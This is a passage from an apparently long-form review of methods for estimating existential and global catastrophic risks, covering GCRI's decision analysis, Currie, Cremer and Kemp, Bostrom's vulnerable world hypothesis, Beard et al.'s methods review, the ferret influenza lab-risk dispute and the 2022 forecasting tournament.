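In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) takes a position between people who want to quantify everything and others who oppose quantifying anything so uncertain. GCRI is willing to quantify, but only when it has "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so".

In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum explains when it is worth quantifying risks. Nuclear power reduces the risk from climate change but may help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. If energy conservation and renewable power can reduce emissions without that danger, and are clearly preferable, officials can choose them without quantifying the risks. But if nuclear power might be the better option, officials need numbers to determine whether it reduces one risk by more than it increases the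 other.

By Baum's standards, events given a 70% probability should happen about seven times in ten, and everyone with the same information should agree with the analysis. Analysts can rarely meet either standard for global catastrophes. The institute's own model of nuclear war draws on 60 historical incidents, but while near misses show how often the world has gone part of the way to war, they don't show how often such incidents would lead to one. Baum recommends starting with a small analysis to see whether a larger one would be worth the time, and talking to the intended users, since officials do not always want an analysis.

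The hard cases are choices that force a comparison nobody has a rigorous basis for making. One of Baum's examples is whether to develop advanced AI that could help reduce many risks but also create new ones. GCRI offers no rule for such cases beyond careful judgment about whether an analysis would be worth the effort. A break-even threshold requires less evidence than a point estimate because officials need only judge whether the risk is above or below a stated level. They may be able to give reasons for that judgment in public even when they could not defend any particular figure.

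## Arguments for research that produces concepts and explores possibilities

Cost-benefit calculations start from an existing list of dangers. An analyst can ask whether the risk from engineered pandemics exceeds a threshold only after somebody has thought of engineered pandemics. Researchers who favour concepts over estimates suspect that the list is incomplete and that the people who compiled it searched too narrowly.

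### Hot and cold searches

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues that modern science is poorly suited to finding what is missing. Currie compares scientists to molecules, which move slowly when cold and in erratic leaps when hot. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through solutions close to what they already believe. In a hot search, they jump to distant solutions, including untried ones and ones that have failed before.

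Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, because they expect the odd numbers. But the next term is 11 if the rule is "one, then the odd primes", and 2 if the terms are the decimal digits of 359/2645. A cold searcher tries 9 and similar answers, while a hot searcher gives less weight to expectation and is more likely to try 2.

Currie defines a researcher's creativity by the chance that they will attempt a solution far from their own prior beliefs, and a group's creativity by the chance that its members will explore a wide range of solutions. A creative group doesn't need creative members, since cautious people who start from very different beliefs can explore a wide range between them. Daring people may add little to the group's knowledge if nobody keeps track of what the others tried.

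Currie thinks scientists' incentives favour cold searches. Since the Second World War, funding has depended on panels of other scientists, who usually want to see explicit goals and likely results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a radical idea also puts the careers of junior staff at risk. Only 3–4% of British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so few can risk working on an idea that will probably fail. Even considering an unpopular idea can damage a scientist's reputation, which the philosopher Huw Price calls a reputation trap.

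Cold searches are efficient when researchers know roughly where the answers lie, which they often don't with existential risks. Many of the events have no precedent, and the systems involved are what Currie calls "wild", because their parts interact strongly and outside shocks disrupt them. For instance, an extreme solar flare could knock out every satellite, and the effects on trade, health and politics would then reinforce one another. There may also be dangers that researchers haven't thought of. Under these conditions, staying close to familiar ideas may be no safer than exploring very different ones.

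Currie calls a scientific community "well adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the conditions in which it works. Scientists adapt to their incentives without help, but Currie argues that these incentives do not suit the study of existential risk.

The argument that science is conservative is informal, and Currie concedes that there are glaring exceptions. The evidence that speculation is productive comes mostly from sciences that study the past. For more than a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups. In 2017 Matthew Baron and two colleagues reanalysed the fossils and drew a different family tree. Critics who tried to restore the old tree found only weak support for it. This left the question open, and researchers could pursue hypotheses they would previously have ruled out.

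Palaeontologists, however, can hope to find a fossil that refutes a bad idea. Ideas about future catastrophe are much harder to refute, because nobody can find evidence about a technology that does not exist yet. Currie also admits that his account does not clearly separate creative searches from chaotic ones, so someone who proposed dangers at random would count as highly creative.

Currie (2021) later offered a partial answer, which is to judge a speculation by what it does for an inquiry rather than by how much evidence supports it. *wild thing*, an essay on the philosophy of palaeontology, summarises the standard: a speculation may go beyond the evidence if it is empirically grounded and helps researchers find more evidence. An idea can pass this test before anyone knows whether it is true. But the test can be applied only after people have worked on the idea for some time, so it is little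 help to a funder choosing among proposals.

### Contested values, single threats and emergency powers

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and the view that people should create as much total well-being as possible. Both worked in the field they criticise, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

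Cremer and Kemp argue that these values are built into the field's definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technical progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord defines existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to their potential before they know what it consists of.

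Probability estimates depend on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the coming century and still give different probabilities because one regards a contented but stagnant world as a catastrophe and the other does not. Cremer and Kemp accept that Ord's one-in-six estimate succeeded as public communication but, like Narayanan and Kapoor, fear that a number makes personal intuitions look objective.

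To show that the underlying values are unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group than the utilitarians they are discussing. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the public would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular view may be correct. They argue that a field concerned with everyone's survival takes a risk if it relies on a single contested view of what is worth saving.

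Cremer and Kemp also object to taking threats one at a time and asking whether each could kill everyone, because this overlooks how fragile societies are. A volcanic eruption far smaller than a supervolcano's could be catastrophic if it disabled critical infrastructure. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might pose no direct threat of global catastrophe, but if a war stopped the spraying for a long period, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly.

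This part of the critique counts against stories as well as numbers. They think researchers rank AI above climate change partly because data constrains speculation about AI less, which makes it easier to tell a complete story of how everyone dies. They warn that a field looking for one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They wrote this in 2021, when there was far less evidence about advanced AI than there is now, but the general warning still applies, and it echoes Bostrom's warning about good-story bias.

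Cremer and Kemp's last worry is that attempts to prevent catastrophe will themselves do harm. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to seize exceptional powers in an emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war became the justification for letting the president alone order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives could use more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. That is only a correlation, and countries with such provisions may differ in other ways. The historical cases are evidence that fear concentrates power, but they are weaker evidence that this makes catastrophe more likely.

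Cremer and Kemp propose several reforms:

- Researchers should study how extinction might happen separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures.
- They should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly.
- They should adopt methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine hazards together with vulnerability, exposure and the risks of the response.
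- The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

They also want bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies to be taken more seriously, and cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification as evidence that such agreements can work. They support assemblies by citing theoretical work suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of more able individuals, and climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes. Those assemblies could draw on a large body of climate science, but citizens comparing engineered pandemics with loss of control over AI would have much less research to draw on.

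### Boring apocalypses

Three legal scholars had already worked out one alternative to threat-by-threat analysis. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is how the two come into contact. An earthquake endangers a city only if its buildings can fall down and it stands in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues multiply the three terms but give no units or values, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula. The multiplication means that a hazard does no harm without both vulnerability and exposure, and that a small hazard can be disastrous where both are large.

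The "boring" apocalypses of the title result from such small hazards, or from slow, complex and undramatic processes. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by categories familiar from law. Some result from omission, such as the lack of a system for deflecting asteroids, and some from negligence, such as the worldwide spread of uniform staple crops that a single engineered disease could attack. Others are intentional, as when a nuclear power plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack and accepts some risk of accidental war to make its threat believable.

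Asking where societies are vulnerable reveals problems that the older approach leaves out. Someone who asks whether a crop disease could kill everyone will probably answer no and move on, without noticing how many countries depend on the same few crops. Asking where the food supply is weak brings out that dependence, and researchers can then look for remedies before knowing which disease, war or eruption will strike. Law and public administration also become relevant, since many of the weaknesses lie in institutions. Liu and colleagues warn that safety would be merely "symbolic" if humanity eliminated the threat of nuclear war and pandemics, only to succumb to social strife or ecological collapse a few decades later.

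Their framework is very hard to refute. It fits equally well with the historical work they cite, which describes civilisations collapsing slowly, and with the historian Niall Ferguson's view that they can fall suddenly after a slight disturbance. Their tables also cover biological ageing, hostile aliens and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. The best defence is Currie's later test, that a classification is useful if it leads people to weaknesses they would have missed. Many of the individual entries, such as the uniformity of staple crops, can also be studied through ordinary research.

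The approach also depends on a claim about probability. Liu and colleagues describe indirect routes to extinction as "potentially more likely" than spectacular ones, which is much of the reason for studying them, but they offer no figures to support this. They also admit that the extra complexity makes it harder to frame a response, and leave open whether the gain justifies the added difficulty.

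Its spread is hard to measure. Cremer and Kemp found that the paper had 24 citations in May 2021, against a combined 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer. A 2024 anthology that reprinted the paper describes the paper's approach as "now widely adopted", but the only examples the editors give there are other chapters of the same book.

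### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A far more famous concept comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

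To show what luck means here, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could easily make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, they would have been enough to ruin civilisation. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

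The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade.

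Easily made bombs are only one possibility. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or give millions of ordinary people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to disaster. An experiment with a hidden flaw might destroy the world. These distinctions matter for policy because surveillance might catch a lone bomber but would not stop two governments from racing to strike first. Bostrom also derives less drastic advice, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

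Bostrom gives no probability of drawing a black ball in the paper, but he uses probabilities in his reasoning. He argues that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the danger from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would require, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, that removes about a tenth of the risk, and if it covers six, about a twentieth. This useful and far from obvious conclusion depends on a guess about probabilities.

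Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. However many beneficial technologies people invent, one that could destroy civilization may remain undiscovered. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He presents it chiefly as a way to bring neglected considerations to light.

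The vulnerable world hypothesis also spread for reasons other than its merits. Cremer and Kemp point to a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, a popular podcast and a magazine article. The urn and black ball are easy to remember, and so is Bostrom's most notorious illustration, a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around their neck. A reader commenting on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay about the hypothesis, complains that critics often misread Bostrom on surveillance.

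Both sides are partly right. Bostrom says that he does not judge whether more surveillance would be good overall, and acknowledges that it could entrench despots. But in a box of policy implications at the start of the paper, he states that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention appears. Cremer and Kemp reply that aspiring autocrats could use this advice, and that it rests on a thought experiment. Readers can overlook the conditions attached to a vivid concept as easily as the qualifications attached to an estimate.

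Bostrom also says that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, so governments would have to decide whether to build one before they knew whether they needed it. They would be accepting a definite risk of tyranny to avert a danger of unknown size. The concept helps people recognize this choice, but only an estimate of the probability, or at least a bound on it, could help them decide.

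### What to fund first

Currie's account gives no way to rank dangers. His remark that even a little knowledge that might lower the chance of extinction is worth having applies equally to every danger. His account does suggest funding many different cheap exploratory projects without trying to predict which will succeed. Currie mentions US National Science Foundation grants for unorthodox work, and a journal that publishes any result its reviewers consider methodologically sound. This policy would not help a government choose between vaccine factories and emergency food stores if it could afford only one.

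Cremer and Kemp call for a more evidence-based and replicable way of setting priorities, but do not supply one. They would first exclude implausible dangers, and they define a plausible pathway as one consistent with background knowledge. This test might rule out the most fanciful threats, but asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war would all pass, and it gives no way to rank them. For the dangers that remain, they want researchers to ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, which requires probabilities, or at least comparisons between them.

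Their better answer is that citizens should set the priorities, because some disputes over priorities are about values, such as how much weight to give people who are not yet born, and experts have no special authority to settle those. A citizens' assembly would still want to know how likely each danger is, and its specialist advisers would have to give an estimate or a ranking, or admit that they cannot tell.

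By thinking about vulnerability, officials can sometimes avoid judging how likely each hazard is, when one measure, such as a more varied food supply, protects against several. But this approach cannot help them choose between a more varied food supply and research on AI safety, which protect against largely different hazards. Neither Currie nor Cremer and Kemp explain how to make that choice without some judgment of likelihood.

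## Reviews of the methods behind published estimates

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published, quantified claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and examined how people had arrived at them. Some of the claims concern extinction, others the collapse of civilisation, and others only an event, such as a large eruption, that might lead to either.

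The reviewers judged each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method lets researchers use the limited evidence, including evidence from other disciplines. Handling of uncertainty is whether the method lets them state how unsure they are and correct for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group has the time and skill to apply the method. Utility is whether the results are credible to scientists and others and help people choose policies.

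### How the methods work

Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument, use almost no evidence about particular dangers. Researchers using different versions of that argument have put the chance of human extinction anywhere from below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years to 20% over the next century.

Analysts who extrapolate work from past events to future ones, as geologists do with eruptions, or from small events to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Short records can mislead them. An event with a true probability of 0.4% a year has about a 67% chance of not happening in 100 years, and an analyst who saw no such event in that time would set the risk too low. The risk analyst Gordon Woo therefore recommends also counting near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth.

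When an event has no precedent, analysts can break it into a chain of steps and multiply the conditional probabilities. Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Rowe and Beard set out the terms, which multiply to

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 per year.

Hellman counted three events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year, that might have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and one of the three did. The other two terms in the estimate are the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon and the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Both rest on the personal estimates of people involved in the 1962 crisis. Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to avoid seeming alarmist.

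Fault trees are a more elaborate method, in which analysts start from a failure and work backwards to its possible causes, joining them with "and" where all must occur and "or" where any one is enough. Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to get their very wide range for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They took the rate of crises from Hellman's count, with 0.02 a year as the most likely value and 0.06 as the maximum, so Hellman's omissions also affected their result.

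In a Bayesian network, analysts replace the "and" and "or" links with tables of conditional probabilities. This lets them represent causes that influence one another and update the network when they learn something new. Other researchers adapt existing scientific models, such as climate projections or simulations of influenza, and examine the extreme results. Scientists seldom build these models to study catastrophes, so an extreme result may reflect a real risk or a failure of the model.

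The remaining methods rely on opinion. One person may give a best guess, or researchers may survey many people and average their guesses. Some researchers give more weight to people who did well on test questions. In structured elicitation, researchers also try to improve the answers. The best-known version is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price reflects their combined estimate. This is a poor fit for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that it will happen.

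Beard and colleagues rated the methods as follows:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
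| Individual judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation have the best overall ratings, but all three are hard for a small group to use. When the review appeared, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

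These ratings are informal judgments, and they have changed between reviews. In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation high for rigour, but two years later its rating was low. Individual judgment's rating for handling uncertainty fell from high to very low. The reviewers had defined the criteria somewhat differently, which explains part of the change. They also discuss a study that asked experts the same question about sea level two years apart, and point out that when answers change, it is hard to tell whether the experts learned something or had little basis for their first answer. The same doubt applies to the ratings, and nobody can settle it by comparing how well the methods have predicted human extinction, because it has never happened.

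### Opinion and the survival of weak estimates

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their 66 sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI. Researchers had built fault trees for AI, but a fault tree needs probabilities for its parts, and there was no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them.

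Other sciences have long used opinion successfully, and the reviewers object only to its careless use. With a few hours of training, most people can learn to judge how reliable their own estimates are, but few of those who published estimates mentioned such training or stated how uncertain they were.

Some figures were never meant as predictions. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change includes a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern needed a discount rate and chose the highest rate he thought defensible, apparently with Martin Rees's similar statements in mind. The figure does not estimate the danger from climate change, although a reader could easily assume so from the review's title.

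A survey can yield two different estimates of the same risk, because multiplying the median answers for each step may not give the median of respondents' overall estimates. Suppose three people estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI and the chance that it then causes extinction. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 50% for both. The median for each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives overall estimates of 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

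Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. One estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is widely cited, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. The reviewers blame reputation, because people who admit uncertainty seem less credible and people who explain their reasoning give critics something to attack. Audiences also seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few "experts" as to a large, careful one. If so, overconfidence and unexplained reasoning can make an estimate more influential, even though they make it less scientifically credible.

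The reviewers recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states a probability and its confidence in that probability separately. In 2013, for instance, the panel wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, and the confidence level reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. If risk researchers did this, an asteroid estimate and an AI estimate could give the same probability without seeming equally well founded.

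### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

The largest disagreement in the review concerns experiments that alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads worldwide. US records showed four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. In simple models, the chance of wide spread was between 5% and 60%. The product is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

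Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and that the calculation ignored the precautions at the Rotterdam laboratory where Fouchier works. Fouchier kept the same two-part model but began with fewer than one infection in 70,000 person-years, and then applied a series of reductions:

| Adjustment | Multiply by | Result |
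|---|---|---|
| **Chance of infection per person-year** | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Chance that an infection spreads** | | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
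| Virus spreads less easily | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the two final results gives between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per person-year. In a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier expects an infection to spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

Beard and colleagues say the two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million. For a ten-person laboratory, the factor is 30 to 40 million, which comes from multiplying a difference of about 2,000-fold in the chance of infection by one of 20,000-fold in the chance of spread. Fouchier acknowledges that the effect of the cabinets, equipment and training is unknown, and assumes that it is at least tenfold.

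Modest disagreements can add up to a gap of this size. Suppose two analysts multiply seven probabilities, and one sets each at 0.3 while the other sets each at 0.03. They differ by only a factor of ten on any single term, but their products are

0.3⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.03⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹,

which differ by a factor of ten million. This happens because one analyst is lower on every term. If the errors were independent, some would be too high and others too low, and they would partly cancel. Suppose each term could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, with equal weight on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of each term then has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29, and the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √7 × 0.29, or about 0.76. About 95% of the products would fall within 1.5 powers of ten of the middle, a range of about a thousandfold. Beard and colleagues accordingly warn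 that analysts overstate their uncertainty if they simply multiply all the lowest values together and all the highest.

Fouchier's adjustments all push the estimate down, and some of them depend on each other. Workers can take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine only if somebody notices the exposure. If both always happen, they multiply the risk by 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002. If 1% of exposures went unnoticed, and neither measure applied to those, the average would be

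0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.012,

which is six times higher. The 1% is invented, but a small chance of a shared failure can easily outweigh everything else in a long product of safety measures. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is also far larger than the risk Fouchier calculates, which is the problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described for particle colliders.

In their 2015 *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that seeing no infections does not prove that the rate is close to zero. If the true rate were three divided by the number of laboratory-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this gives an upper limit of about 0.15% a year, nearly as high as the rate they started with. They add that viruses have infected workers in or from high-security laboratories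 in other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections. They prefer the record of a US government institute that counted hours of actual work, which they translate into about a 1% chance of infection per full-time year. With that record, their estimate per worker is about two billion times Fouchier's.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Fouchier wanted to resume the experiments and Lipsitch and Inglesby supported a pause in funding for them. But Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative, invited others to modify it, and based its main terms on recorded accidents and published models. Fouchier's figure depends much more on assumptions about how much the precautions reduce the risk, so it deserves less confidence, even though they must reduce it to some extent.

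A review of methods can support that kind of criticism, but it cannot determine the true risk. Both estimates come from the same simple model, which Beard and colleagues rate low for rigour, and experience has not shown which estimate is closer to the truth. At a 0.2% annual chance of infection, there is about an 82% chance that 100 laboratory-years would pass without one, so a century of laboratory-years with no infections would be unsurprising under either estimate.

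### Using scenarios to produce estimates

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel evaluated ways of estimating extinction risk in 2013. Rowe and Beard list the evaluation's nine criteria, which include effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel likewise found that no method was best overall. They recommended giving the results of all the methods to a panel of experts, who would consider them before making their own estimates. Beard and colleagues object that this would be expensive and would merge quite different perspectives. They would rather researchers chose the method that suits their purpose.

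One of the methods that Tonn and Stiefel examined brings numbers and narratives together. An assessor imagines a way in which humanity might go extinct, and judges how representative it is both of all possible futures and of the futures that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this until the scenarios cover most of the ways extinction could happen, and then estimates what share of all futures end that way. If every scenario on the list ends in extinction, the two judgments are related by

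P(extinction) = P(listed scenarios) / P(listed scenarios | extinction).

Suppose the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 1% and account for half of all the ways humanity could die out. The chance of extinction is then 2%, or 10% if they account for only a tenth. The assessor must therefore guess how much the list leaves out, which is what researchers such as Currie worry about. Still, the method makes that guess explicit, whereas someone who offers a single overall figure can ignore it. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody had yet used the method well in this field.

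For an unpublished study of natural pandemics, David Manheim consulted infectious disease experts who had little experience with probabilities and tended to deny that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. The experts then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought it impossible, but now had a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

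Here a scenario helped the experts answer a question they had dismissed. It may also have led them to raise their estimates, since people often find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Nobody can check whether their final answers were more accurate than their first ones. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. A survey that collected only numbers could easily have missed both their reasons and their reluctance.

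Superforecasters had not estimated the chance of human extinction when Beard and colleagues wrote, but they have since done so in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

### Severity, effort and usefulness

Beard and colleagues deliberately left out severity. In a reply published in the same journal, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum argues that it cannot be left out, because the probability of an existential catastrophe has two parts:

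P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough | event).

The first part might be the chance of a nuclear war, and the second the chance that such a war would destroy civilisation. The second depends largely on how well the survivors cope, and studying that requires a different kind of research.

Figures from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which Rowe and Beard reproduce, show how much this matters. Pamlin and Armstrong give nuclear war and pandemics the same 5% chance, over a century, of reaching a level that could trigger the collapse of civilisation. For permanent collapse or extinction, they give 0.005% for nuclear war and 0.0001% for pandemics, a 50-fold difference. Beard and colleagues criticise the report for not explaining clearly where its probabilities came from, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of Baum's point than as estimates of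 the dangers.

Severity is just as uncertain in the influenza dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that a pandemic infects 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kills 1% to 60% of those infected. Those inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, but their article reports 2 million to 1.4 billion, an error in a multiplication of only three terms.

Baum also finds that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but reply that the field could easily improve both ease of use and quality. Their original review partly supports this. Explaining one's reasoning takes little effort, and an hour of training in probability noticeably improved people's forecasts of world events. But such measures would not make a guess about AI as rigorous as a good climate model.

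Like Cremer and Kemp, they observe that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry value judgments, which affect the second part of Baum's formula.

Baum's last point is that an analysis should help someone make a decision. Baum (2019) gives the example of nuclear disarmament in an earlier essay, *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nuclear weapons may make a major war less likely but more destructive, so an official who knew only how disarmament would change the probability of war could not tell whether disarmament was a good idea.

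Baum notes that most agencies deal with smaller and more frequent dangers, and that leaders of nuclear-armed states seldom think in terms of formal risk analysis. Researchers often study existential risk because they care about it, and must then find an audience. Baum recommends studying decision-makers as well as the risks, and looking for measures that also serve their existing goals. This further complicates an already difficult analysis, but Baum considers it vital for reducing the risks.

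## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised is the largest attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, says the organisers held it because they had found only scattered earlier estimates, with definitions too different to compare. They spent about six months writing definitions so that everyone would forecast the same events.

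### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). In the third stage, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts to debate the questions and forecast again. Participants made their final forecasts in the fourth stage. They could earn money for accuracy and for written arguments that persuaded others.

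Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict other participants' forecasts and earn more for closer predictions. The idea is that participants can best predict what other careful forecasters will conclude by thinking carefully about the question themselves.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal that predates the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this a "silver-standard" measure. They would trust it only where it has been shown to work, for instance by predicting real outcomes. Its weakness is that it doesn't penalize shared mistakes. If all the participants overestimate a danger by the same amount, they can still predict one another perfectly.

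The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median forecasts in FRI's results were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Unlike Ord's estimates, the extinction figures do not include catastrophes that people survive.

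Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against about 2%), but less likely to kill everyone. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the chance that it would cause extinction differed eightfold. The answers may partly reflect how little money AI safety already received. When the organisers asked at the end how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear war first.

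### Why few people changed their minds

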